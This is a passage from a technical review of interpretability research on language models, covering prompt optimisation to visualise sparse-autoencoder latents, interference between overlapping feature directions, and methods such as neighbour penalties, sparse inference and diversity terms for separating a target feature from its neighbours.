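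Three raters, one of them an author of the study, saw an explanation of each latent, its top dataset passages and three prompts in random order, one each from plain GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty, and ADAPT. They rated each prompt from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset passages). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

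For plain GCG, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645, so activation accounts for about 42% of the variation in ratings. Most prompts with an activation ratio above 1 were clear, but the relationship was weaker at lower activations. ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than GCG's, as expected, since ADAPT usually reaches higher activations.

These results are consistent with the claim about low activations but are weak evidence for it, because a stalled search can also produce a confusing prompt with a low activation even when no overlapping feature contributes. The choice of latents may also have strengthened the correlation. Adding ten latents because their prompts had high activations widened the range of activations, and correlations tend to be larger over a wider range.

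The rating scale was not designed to detect interference. It has no level for a prompt that clearly shows the expected pattern but also contains an unrelated subject. A rater could reasonably give a 5 to a prompt for the magnets latent that mentioned both magnets and a superhero. The raters had also already read an explanation of the latent. A researcher who doesn't know what the latent means would have a harder task and would be more likely to include the superhero in the label.

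With a weight of 1, the fluency penalty made the ratings for GCG slightly less spread out but no higher overall. The effect may have been small because the penalty was too mild for latents in late layers, whose activations are large. But even a stronger penalty might not reduce interference, since a natural sentence can be about two subjects. It might only make a mixed prompt more convincing.

Of the two neurons in Pythia 12B, only L10.N5 fits the claim, because L3.N1000 stays mixed even at its highest activations. For latents, the ratings suggest that a high activation ratio is a reasonable sign that the prompt contains the target's pattern, but they don't show that everything else in the prompt belongs to the target.

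### Optimising for two latents at once

Some experiments have produced mixed prompts on purpose, which shows which combinations of features a text can actually activate. A plain sum of two activations is a poor target, because the search can maximise one latent and ignore the other. The experimenters who worked on GPT-2 and Gemma 1 tried a sum, a minimum and a maximum before settling on what they call an $L_{0.1}$ norm, which Cardoso and colleagues later adopted. For activations $a$ and $b$, it is

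$$\left(a^{0.1}+b^{0.1}\right)^{10}.$$

This formula strongly favours balance. Activations of 5 and 5 score 5,120, activations of 9 and 1 score about 3,260, and activations of 10 and 0 score only 10, although all three pairs have the same sum. The score also rises steeply as soon as the weaker latent becomes active. If one activation stays at 10 and the other goes from 0 to 0.01, the score rises from 10 to about 580. Interference that barely activates the second latent would therefore increase the score a lot. Researchers who use this score need to check the two activations separately, because a high score doesn't mean that both features are clearly present.

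The first test used two latents in GPT-2, one for legalisation and one for Wonder Woman. The experimenters tried to write a text by hand that would activate both on the same token. One attempt ended with "If cannabis was legalized Wonder-weed". The Wonder Woman latent activated on "Wonder-" and the legalisation latent on "weed", but no token activated both. EPO found a prompt that activated both on one token, but only when the fluency penalty was very low, and neither activation reached its usual maximum.

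Cardoso and colleagues explain why some pairs of latents are hard to combine. A local latent responds to one or a few particular tokens, and each position in a prompt holds only one token. A latent that responds to "syn" and one that responds to "bit" or "little" are therefore rarely both strongly active at the same position. A latent that responds to a broad subject is easier to combine with another, because earlier words can establish the subject.

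The successful prompts follow this pattern. For a latent about the Marvel films and one that responds to "bit", ADAPT produced a prompt that mentions the Avengers and ends in "bits". The latents for Marvel and magnets both respond to broad subjects, and their joint prompt contains the phrase "Stark magnet", which covers both subjects in two words because Tony Stark is a Marvel superhero.

"Stark magnet" shows that a real text can activate a latent for magnets and a latent for superheroes together, as in the invented examples used earlier to explain interference. It doesn't show that either latent interferes with the other. Cardoso and colleagues don't report how much the two directions overlap, or how the activations compare with those from optimising each latent alone. If the directions are perpendicular, each latent's activation comes from its own subject.

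These experiments also suggest that a broad latent could interfere with a local target more than another local latent does, even if the broad latent overlaps less with the target. The other local latent may rarely be active on the same token as the target, while the search can activate the broad latent through the surrounding words and still keep the target's token. Nobody has tested this prediction.

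Work on BERT suggests how much having to use real words limits mixing. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) optimised a continuous input vector for each of 924 neurons without requiring it to match a word. These vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the most activating single word, although a longer text might close some of the gap. The vectors did not resemble any word closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.124 to the nearest one.

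Baeumel and colleagues also optimised a vector for many neurons at once, choosing neurons that a particular word activates strongly. With 250 to 450 neurons, the vectors came close in meaning to real words. A large group of neurons rules out most of the mixtures that the search could use to activate a single neuron. In feature visualisation, a score based on several related latents might likewise leave less room for unrelated features than a score based on one.

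### Which other latents are active?

No published study of prompts optimised for one latent seems to report every other latent active on the same token. Without such a list, a reader can see that a prompt mentions superheroes but can't tell whether a superhero latent was active, how strongly, or whether its direction overlaps with the target's.

The closest studies compared sets of active latents for other purposes, and neither maximised one latent and then examined the rest. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the most active latents on prompts optimised to get around a model's safety training. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed one token of a text so that its most active latents would resemble those of an unrelated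 text. A single well-chosen token could nearly double the number of these latents the two texts shared.

Li and colleagues also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active latents. A list of the latents active on an optimised prompt would therefore need to be compared with lists from ordinary texts about the same subject. Some of the unexpected latents would probably be active on those texts too, so their presence would not show that the search had exploited them.

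## How much learned features overlap, and whether the overlap carries meaning

The interference a search can exploit in a language model depends on the angles between the model's features. The true features are unknown, so researchers instead measure the overlap between SAE latents, between single-token vectors, or between directions they build from contrasting words.

### Overlap in trained dictionaries

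Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, used dictionaries of 32,768 latents for two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. In the residual stream at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, 85.5% of the overlaps between latents were below 0.1. The remaining 14.5% is far more than expected from random directions in the model's 512-dimensional activation space, where only about 1% of pairs would reach 0.1. Strong overlap was much rarer. When Gong and colleagues grouped latents using a threshold of 0.4, the vast majority of groups contained a single latent.

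Figures for all pairs can hide close neighbours. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured closest neighbours in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a direction's closest neighbour would typically have an overlap of about 0.08, but the learned directions had substantially closer neighbours. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with an overlap above 0.97, so almost any text that raises one readout also raises the other.

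Near-duplicates like these may do little harm. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 and 1,536 latents. For pairs with an overlap above 0.5, the overlap explained 87% of the variation in how similarly the two latents activated. Latents that overlap heavily therefore tend to respond to the same texts, so a prompt that mixes them would mostly combine related content. This may not hold within one dictionary, where the sparsity penalty discourages two latents from responding to the same text.

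Overlap also varies between SAEs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) examined two SAEs for Google's Gemini and took the 22 latents in each that best detected words beginning with "a" or with pairs of letters such as "ac". The median overlap among them was 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. The larger SAE also kept twice as many latents active at once, so size may not explain the whole difference. In the smaller SAE, the other spellings would interfere far more with a search for any one of them.

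*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) looked at the vectors that models assign to tokens before the first layer. In almost all the models, most overlaps were positive, whereas random directions would have positive and negative overlaps equally often. The vectors may all share a component. If so, it would add about the same amount to every prompt's score and hardly affect which prompt scores highest.

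### Overlap created by the dictionary

A dominant direction in the activations can also distort the dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, where 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. The variance is so concentrated because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens.

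Each SAE used between 38 and 106 latents, about 1% of those in use, to describe the dominant direction, although one latent pointing along it would have been enough. These latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, pointed partly along the dominant direction and partly elsewhere. When several tiles are active together, the parts that point elsewhere can cancel, just as the superhero and tax law directions in the three-vector example add up to the magnets direction. TopK training limits only the number of active latents, so it does not favour one exact latent over several partial ones.

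In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important latent that pointed away from the dominant direction. This did 88% to 100% as much damage to the model's predictions as removing the whole latent, as expected if the removal broke the cancellation. The tiles also changed between training runs. At most 2.6% had a close match in a second run, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents in the five most affected models.

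Overlap between two tiles is therefore largely an accident of SAE training and poor evidence that the model relates two subjects. Most of the experiments on prompts for latents used Gemma 2 2B, which is one of the least affected models but still has tiles. A prompt optimised for a tile might show only which tokens produce massive activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tiles were active almost exclusively on the marker that opens every text.

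### Two views of overlap

Researchers also disagree about whether the overlap that belongs to the model itself carries meaning. Some see it as a side effect of packing many features into few dimensions. On this view, the model spreads its feature directions as far apart as it can and filters out the remaining interference as noise. This view motivates training dictionaries whose feature directions overlap less.

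On the other view, related features point in related directions, which helps the model because what it learns about one feature partly carries over to the other. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) traces this idea to Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, who in 1986 described automatic generalisation as one of the most interesting properties of distributed representations, which spread each concept over many units.

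Both kinds of overlap can exist in the same model. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls them incidental and structural interference. Incidental interference occurs between unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. These subjects almost never appear in the same text, so the model can reuse the same dimensions for both and tell them apart by context. Structural interference occurs between features whose relationship the model needs to represent, such as the days of the week.

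Ivanov and colleagues illustrate structural interference with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors point to the corners of a triangle in one plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. The overlap is −0.5 between any two of rock, paper and scissors, −1 between heads and tails, and 0 between features from different games. Related features can thus have negative overlaps, so a search for "rock" in this space would avoid "paper".

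### Directions built from opposites

Some of the best evidence that overlap carries meaning in language models comes from directions that researchers built themselves. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied 28 scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's token vector from the other's, rescaled the differences to the same length and averaged them. In Gemma 3 12B, many of the directions were nearly perpendicular, but many others overlapped by 0.1 to 0.3.

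These overlaps matched human associations. For example, in a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, words rated as soft also tended to be rated as kind. Across all pairs of scales, the overlap between the model's directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between people's ratings.

Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same pattern inside two language models, using the directions for 32 scales at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. Three dimensions captured more than 45% of the variance among the 32 directions in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the directions were perpendicular, three dimensions would capture about 9%.

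Kozlowski and Boutyline also pushed the activation vectors for a word along one scale, then asked the model to place the word on another. The more the two scales overlapped, the more the word's placement on the second scale tended to shift. For instance, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" should make the model more likely to call it soft.

These results could also occur if the underlying features were perpendicular. In the soft–hard list, the soft words may also sound more pleasant than the hard ones. If the model has separate features for softness and pleasantness, the averaged direction contains some of each. It then overlaps with kind–cruel, which also contains pleasantness, and steering along it has the same side effects. The studies therefore show that directions built from word lists share meaningful components, but not that single features overlap.

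Saini and colleagues built some of their behaviour directions by contrasting texts with and without the behaviour. A prompt optimised to visualise such a direction may express something else that differed between the two sets of texts. That difference would be part of the direction itself, so its appearance in the prompt would not be interference.

### How correlated data make overlap useful

This ambiguity does not arise for the small models in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They compress and reconstruct a record of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage, so each word is a feature.

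In one of these networks, the direction for "Christmas" overlaps positively with the direction for "December", so December strengthens the Christmas readout when both words are present. When all twelve months are present, their contributions almost cancel, so the network does not wrongly output "Christmas".

The network needs related words to reconstruct some words well. It barely recovers "Beatles" when given that word alone. In real passages, related words such as the band members' surnames add to the readout, and this context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages containing the word. When the same context appears without "Beatles", a negative bias and a ReLU suppress the false signal. The single-word prompt "Beatles" would therefore visualise this network's Beatles readout poorly, although it names the feature exactly.

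Training can favour such arrangements because they need smaller weights. Giving each of $d$ features a direction of full length takes a total squared weight of about $d$, but if the features are correlated enough to share $m$ dimensions, $m$ is enough. Weight decay therefore pushes the network towards sharing. In the experiments, words clustered by topic when the network had 200 dimensions and less when it had 800, but the clusters returned with weight decay. Developers often train language models with weight decay too, so similar clusters could form in them.

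Even in these small networks, correlation did not make all interference useful. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, but recovering 4,073 others required a nonlinear step to filter out interference.

Features can also seem related because they share a few underlying quantities. The same study trained a network to compare the positions of 1,000 American cities, with no correlations between cities in the data. The network learned each city's coordinates, and its activation vectors formed a map. Keeping only the directions for the coordinates left the network 93% accurate, while removing them reduced its accuracy to 22%. An SAE with one latent per city would probably give neighbouring cities overlapping directions, so a prompt meant to activate the Seattle latent might drift towards Portland.

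### Why cosines alone mislead

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* calculates the effective interference between two latents by multiplying their overlap by how often they are active together and by the typical product of their activations when both are active.

Suppose two latents have an overlap of 0.5 and are active together on one token in 100,000, where the product of their activations is 100. Their effective interference is 0.0005. A second pair has an overlap of only 0.05, but its latents are active together on one token in 100, where the product is 20. Its effective interference is 0.01, twenty times as much.

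Training an SAE can increase overlap while reducing effective interference. The SAEs in the study had 16,384 latents and were trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. When each latent's encoder and decoder directions were the same, overlap across the whole dictionary rose during training, while effective interference fell from an early peak. This is probably because training on a text pushes two latents' directions towards being perpendicular only if the text activates both, so pairs that rarely activate together get little of this push.

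Prompt optimisation can still combine subjects that appear separately in ordinary texts. In the example, if an optimised prompt activated both latents in the first pair, their full overlap of 0.5 would apply.

The results were different for SAEs with separate encoder and decoder directions, which are most of the SAEs used in visualisation. Latents that were often active together tended to have positively overlapping decoder directions, but one latent's encoder direction hardly overlapped with the other's decoder direction. A search that maximises a latent's activation should therefore gain little from the other latent's decoder direction, while a search that maximises the dot product with the latent's own decoder direction gains the full overlap.

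Interactions between latents were large in these SAEs. When two latents with activations $a$ and $b$ are both active, the squared length of their sum is $a^2 + b^2 + 2abc$, where $c$ is their overlap. Ignoring signs, the $2abc$ terms amounted to roughly 40% to 50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction. This figure applies to the SAE's latents, and interference between the model's true features could be larger or smaller.

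### Errors on combined concepts

If interference disrupts a model's own processing, the model should make more mistakes when it combines concepts whose directions overlap. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.2 3B with two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept a question only if the model could answer each step separately.

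For each step, they took the activation vector at the last token and subtracted the average vector for similar prompts. They calculated how much the two resulting vectors overlapped, ignoring the sign. The model was less accurate when the overlap was larger. When they grouped the questions by overlap, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.855. Grouping averages out much of the variation between questions, so the correlation for single questions is probably weaker.

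Lu and colleagues also used the method to predict which facts the model would get wrong in other languages. They compared the activation vector for a fact in English with a set of directions typical of the target language. In every language they tested, this comparison predicted errors better than a baseline based on the overall error rate.

These vectors each represent a whole question or fact, so they contain many features. Two of them can overlap because they share a feature, even if all feature directions are perpendicular. The results therefore show that similar activation vectors predict errors, but not that interference causes the errors.

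The finding may seem to conflict with the Beatles example, where overlap improved the reconstruction. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out such helpful interference. Both results could hold if overlap helps a model recognise concepts that usually occur together but hurts when the model has to keep concepts separate in an unusual combination, as it often does with optimised prompts.

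### Do separate models share the same overlaps?

Gong and colleagues found 459,229 pairs of latents that had an overlap above 0.4 and dissimilar descriptions, and for which a similar pair existed in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. This suggests that overlap is not purely accidental, because accidental overlap should not recur between the same unrelated features in separately trained models.

They then asked two language models whether each pair had some less obvious connection, and at least one model found a plausible one for 27.7% of the pairs. In a separate test, a language model compared one of these pairs with a pair that had equally dissimilar descriptions but much less overlap. It judged the pair with more overlap to be more related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

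The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, and loosely matching their descriptions will produce some matches by chance. The descriptions may also be wrong, since a language model wrote them. Still, the second test suggests that some overlaps between apparently unrelated latents are structural. That would fit toy experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, in which correlated data led separate networks to learn nearly the same geometry.

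Readers can also easily invent a plausible connection between latents that overlap by accident. Neither language model found a link between a latent for Beethoven and one for frustration, but Gong and colleagues suggest that texts about Beethoven's deafness may connect them. This explanation is plausible, but that alone doesn't show that the overlap is meaningful.

### Do models suppress interference?

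A model that computes with overlapping features must keep small amounts of interference from building up across layers. It should therefore respond more readily to a single feature direction than to a mixture of several. Experiments on open language models have tested this prediction.

The experimenters rotated an activation vector in an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed. They recorded how far they had to rotate it before the activation vector near the end of the model changed by a set amount, then did the same with mixtures of two directions. Let $U$ and $V$ be the amounts needed of each direction alone, and $u$ and $v$ the amounts in a mixture that is just large enough. The experimenters fitted the exponent $p$ in

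$$\left(\frac{u}{U}\right)^p + \left(\frac{v}{V}\right)^p = 1.$$

An exponent of 2 means the model responds as readily to mixtures of the two directions as to the directions themselves. A higher exponent means it responds less readily to the mixtures. In Gemma 2 9B, the exponent averaged 2.42 for directions built from contrasting texts, 2.28 for SAE latents and 2.03 for random directions. Directions built from contrasting texts also gave exponents above 2 in five other models.

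The effect is small. If $U$ and $V$ are equal, an even mixture has to be about 6% larger than a single direction when the exponent is 2.42, and about 4% larger when it is 2.28. The experimenters also note that the model may be robust to small changes and have no mechanism for correcting interference.

Any such suppression happens after the layer where the experimenters changed the vector, so it would not lower an optimised prompt's score at that layer. It could still weaken the prompt's effect on later layers. A prompt that scores well through many weak neighbours might therefore influence the model's output less than you would expect from its score. Nobody has tested this with optimised prompts.

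### Artefact or part of the meaning?

If a prompt meant to activate the magnets latent includes a superhero, the superhero is an artefact if its direction overlaps with the magnets direction only because the model has too few dimensions to keep its features separate. If the motor direction overlaps because motors and magnets often occur together, a full description of the latent should mention motors. But "magnets and motors" would be too broad a label if texts about motors alone rarely activate the latent.

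The subjects of two features don't reliably show whether their overlap carries meaning. Superheroes and magnets seem unrelated, but the training data may well link them because the Marvel character Magneto controls magnetic fields. Even a meaningful overlap can mislead. In the small network, a search could add December and other seasonal words to a prompt until the Christmas readout became positive without the word "Christmas". The prompt would correctly show what the network treats as evidence of Christmas, but not what the readout usually indicates.

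Removing all overlap could therefore remove part of what a direction means. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline tested whitening, a transformation that spreads the token vectors evenly in all directions and so reduces the overlap between scales. Whitening reduced the side effects of steering, but it also lowered the average correlation between the model's placement of words on the 28 scales and people's ratings by about 20%.

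## Separating the target from its neighbours in an optimised prompt

Whitening changes every direction at once. A more selective approach is to leave the dictionary unchanged and estimate how much of one prompt's score comes from the target. Researchers can change what the search maximises, analyse the finished prompt's activation vector, or compare the prompt with other texts. Some of these methods come from work on image models, and others have only a mathematical basis. Few researchers have tried them on optimised prompts.

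### Projecting out a neighbour

In the three-vector example, the magnets direction $d_1 = (1, 0)$ has an overlap of 1/2 with both superheroes, $d_2$, and tax law, $d_3$. To stop superheroes from raising the score, a researcher can remove the part of $d_1$ that lies along $d_2$ and rescale the rest to unit length:

$$\frac{d_1 - (d_1\cdot d_2)\,d_2}{\lVert d_1 - (d_1\cdot d_2)\,d_2\rVert} = (0.866,\,-0.5).$$

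Superheroes add nothing to the score in a search along this new direction. But each unit of tax law now adds 0.866 instead of 0.5, and each unit of magnets adds 0.866 instead of 1, so the two count equally. Projecting out tax law as well leaves no direction to search along, because $d_2$ and $d_3$ span the plane.

Subtracting the neighbours' readouts does not help either. Since $d_2 + d_3 = d_1$, subtracting a multiple $c$ of both gives

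$$d_1\cdot x - c\,(d_2\cdot x + d_3\cdot x) = (1-c)\,d_1\cdot x.$$

With $c = 0.5$, every text scores half as much as before, so the ranking stays the same. Any weighted sum of readouts is the readout of some direction, so linear corrections can only replace one direction with another.

In larger spaces, more of the target can survive when its neighbours are projected out. In the earlier example, where 20 neighbours each overlap the target by 0.3, projecting out all 20 leaves 58% of the target direction's length. If the researcher rescales what is left so that magnets count fully again, anything else along that direction counts 1.7 times as much. Projecting out all the other latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary would generally leave nothing, because 16,383 directions are more than enough to span 2,304 dimensions. The researcher therefore has to choose which neighbours to remove, and the search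 then visualises a slightly different direction from the original target. No published study of optimised prompts seems to have tried projecting out neighbours.

### Penalising active neighbours

A penalty on latent activations can do better than a penalty on readouts because the threshold makes it nonlinear. The score becomes

$$d_1\cdot x - c\sum_{j\neq 1} f_j(x),$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the activation of latent $j$ after its threshold. The table compares this score with the plain readout and with the projected direction. It uses $c = 0.5$ and a JumpReLU threshold of 0.6.

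| Active features and strengths | Plain readout | Superheroes projected out | Penalty on active neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Superheroes 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax law 2 | 1 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Magnets 1, superheroes 1 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Superheroes 1, tax law 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Magnets 2 | 2 | 1.73 | 1 |

When magnets are active at strength 1, each neighbour's readout is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the penalty is zero. When superheroes are active at strength 2, their readout exceeds the threshold, and the penalty cancels what they add to the magnets readout.

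The last two rows show two cases where this fails. Superheroes and tax law together are still indistinguishable from magnets. Magnets at strength 2 raise both neighbours' readouts to 1, so the penalty applies as if the neighbours were present. A TopK SAE with $K = 1$ would avoid this second failure because it would keep only the magnets latent. How well a penalty works therefore depends on how accurately the SAE identifies the active latents.

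A threshold also does not penalise weak interference. Suppose the 20 neighbours from the earlier example each have a threshold of 2, and the search brings all their readouts to 1.9. Without any magnets, they give the target a readout of about 4.2 and incur no penalty.

Above its threshold, a neighbour with an overlap of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the readout per unit of strength, so the penalty weight $c$ must exceed 0.3 for activating that neighbour to lower the overall score. But an ordinary text about magnets probably activates latents for metals and physics, and penalising all of these would push the search away from typical texts about the target. It would make more sense to penalise a few suspected neighbours, and only for activity above their usual level in magnet texts. Near-duplicates of the target should be exempt, since no text can activate one without the other.

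Cardoso and colleagues list being able to add penalties as an advantage of feature visualisation, but they tested only a penalty for fluency. Thompson and colleagues came closer to separating a target from its neighbours when they searched for prompts that make Pythia 12B predict a chosen token. They maximised the model's score for that token minus its score for the strongest rival, and rejected any prompt that contained the token, because the search otherwise often just repeated it. With "dog" as the target, one prompt began with "canine not running" and another with "animaux", the French for "animals". Banning a word evidently doesn't keep related words out of the prompt, so if "superhero" were banned from a search for magnets, the search might well use "Avengers" instead.

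Another drawback of subtracting a rival is that the search can increase the difference by lowering the rival instead of raising the target. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues report that the easiest way to raise a class's probability in an image classifier is often to make the other classes less likely. They got better pictures by maximising the evidence for the class directly, though they add that this may simply be because probabilities are harder to optimise.

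The thresholded penalty avoids this problem, because pushing a neighbour further below its threshold does not improve the score. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, used a ReLU for a similar reason when optimising prompts for two latents at once, so that a very negative value for one latent would not rule out an otherwise good prompt. They also added an offset so that an inactive latent could still guide the search. A penalty does not need this offset, because although its gradient does not show that a swap will activate a neighbour, the search runs the model on every candidate and can reject the swap then.

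Work with images suggests that an optimiser can control many units separately, at least in part. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used an artificial network to design images that drove activity at chosen sites in the primate visual cortex beyond natural levels. They also controlled the sites in whole populations more independently of one another than earlier work had, though not perfectly. Text gives the optimiser much less freedom than pixels do.

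### Listing the active latents

Once a prompt exists, a single run of the model and its SAE gives a full list of the latents active on the token where the search measured its score. Let $e$ be the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, and let the decoder directions have unit length. The readout along the target's decoder direction is then exactly

$$d_1\cdot x = f_1 + \sum_{j\neq 1} f_j\,(d_1\cdot d_j) + d_1\cdot b_{\text{dec}} + d_1\cdot e.$$

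The sum is the interference from known latents, and each term is one latent's contribution. If the search maximised the latent's pre-activation, the dot products use the encoder direction instead of $d_1$, and the total includes the encoder bias.

This calculation takes little compute and would settle the simplest cases. If a superhero latent is active but its overlap with the magnets latent is zero, it adds nothing to the magnets readout at that token. If the error term is large, the question remains open, because the score comes from something the dictionary does not describe.

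The list also includes any mistakes the encoder makes. Superheroes at strength 2 produce the vector (1, 1.73), whose readouts along the three directions are 1, 2 and −1. With a threshold of 0.6, the encoder lists magnets at 1 and superheroes at 2, although no magnets are present. Without the error term, the formula gives a magnets readout of $1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$. The true readout is 1, so the error term must be −1. A strongly negative error along the target direction may therefore mean that the encoder has attributed activity to the target latent that its neighbours already account for.

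### Letting latents compete

Sparse inference can correct some of these mistakes. It searches for a small set of latents that together explain the whole vector, instead of calculating each latent once from its own readout. A simple version repeatedly sets each latent to its readout minus what the other active latents contribute to that readout, replacing negative results with zero.

For the superhero vector, magnets start at 1. Superheroes then get $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, and tax law gets 0. On the next pass, magnets fall to $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$ and superheroes rise to 1.88. One pass later, magnets fall to 0.06. The process converges on superheroes at strength 2 and everything else at 0, which is correct.

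*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) describes BeFOND, a model that uses this kind of explaining away. Each latent is either on or off. The model repeatedly updates the probability that each is on, and positively overlapping latents suppress one another. On artificial data with known features, removing the interactions between latents made BeFOND worse at recovering the true directions, and this effect grew with the overlap. When latents could only excite one another, nearly all of them switched on.

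BeFOND also did well on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 524,288 latents, it scored 0.827 on a test of how well latents can change one attribute of something the model represents without disturbing the others. The best ordinary SAE trained on the same amount of data scored 0.748.

These results are only indirect evidence for reanalysing a prompt with an existing dictionary, because BeFOND learns its own. The paper cites controlled experiments by other researchers, who replaced an SAE's encoder with iterative inference but kept its dictionary. This did not close the gap in recovering features. In the Gemma comparison, another iterative method scored 0.685, below the ordinary SAE. Better inference seems to help less when the dictionary is poor. Nobody seems to have applied either method to prompts optimised for a latent.

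Inference on one vector also cannot distinguish between combinations of strengths that produce the same vector. If the true strengths are (0, 1, 1), the vector is the same as for magnets alone, so the sparsest answer is (1, 0, 0). Competition between latents makes this problem worse, since an active magnets latent accounts for the entire readout of both neighbours and switches them off.

If each feature is independently active on one token in 1,000, magnets alone are about 1,000 times as likely in ordinary text as superheroes and tax law together, but a search that tries thousands of texts could still find the rare combination. The vector alone isn't enough to tell which of the two the search found, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. At the word "superhero", for example, the tax law feature may not be active yet, in which case the superhero latent would show up clearly. It is therefore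 safer to list the active latents at every token, and perhaps in earlier layers, than only where the search measured its score.

### Comparing independent prompts

Repeated searches can show which parts of a prompt are unnecessary. If one prompt for the magnets latent mentions superheroes and another reaches a similar activation without them, superheroes are not needed. Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, because a strongly overlapping neighbour could appear in every prompt. A perfect search would return the same best text every time, including whichever neighbours raise the score most.

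Search methods for text are imperfect, which makes repeated runs more useful. Thompson and colleagues note that EPO has a mild tendency towards diversity, but results can vary widely between runs. In their 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the best activation among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6. A researcher should compare only prompts with similar activations, since a subject may be missing from a weak prompt because the search failed. Each run takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, so 60 runs take over three hours. ADAPT's separate groups provide a few independent prompts in a single run.

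Image searches vary less. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) reports that searches from different random images often converge on similar results. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes an SAE latent in an image-generating model whose dataset examples had no visible theme. Its optimised images, however, showed diagonal compositions regardless of the random start. The latent therefore probably detects diagonal compositions, though a strong neighbour could in principle produce the same agreement.

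To get variety on purpose, researchers can optimise several images together and reward differences between them. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) optimised a batch of images to drive one unit strongly while being as distinct as possible. *Feature Visualization* adds a diversity term to the score,

$$-\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\cos(G_a,\,G_b),$$

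where $G_a$ is a table, treated as one long vector, that records which of a layer's channels respond in the same places in image $a$. The term is higher when the images differ more in style.

In one example from that article, a diversity term removed a misleading detail. The ordinary optimised image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mostly to fur texture. Dataset examples supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, the pressure to make images different can also introduce unrelated objects. Olah and colleagues give eyes as one example, so a diversity term may add the same kind of detail it should help to rule out.

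A text version could compare the latents active on each prompt. Let $g_a$ be the list of activations of every latent except the target on prompt $t_a$. The search would then maximise

$$\sum_a f(t_a) - \gamma\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a}\cos(g_a,\,g_b),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the importance of variety. One prompt might combine magnets with superheroes and another combine magnets with tax law, leaving magnets as the common subject. If the prompts instead had no subject in common, the search might have missed the target, or the latent might be polysemantic. Thompson and colleagues suggest trying diversity terms on language models but did not test any.

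### Several descriptions for one unit

When a unit responds to several subjects, a single visualisation may blend them. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) produced a separate image for each subject, including eight for a neuron that detects grocery stores. The method sorts training images into groups and starts a search from the average of each group. Olah and colleagues say this approach had limited success.

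*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to describe units in language models, but with excerpts from a corpus instead of a prompt search. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts spread over the top 1% of a unit's activations and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then describes what the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster have in common.

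A description's score is the probability that a new text matching it activates the unit more than a control text does, so 0.5 is chance. The table compares PRISM with two methods that give one description per unit: GPT-Explain for GPT-2 XL and Output-Centric for the other models.

| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
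| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

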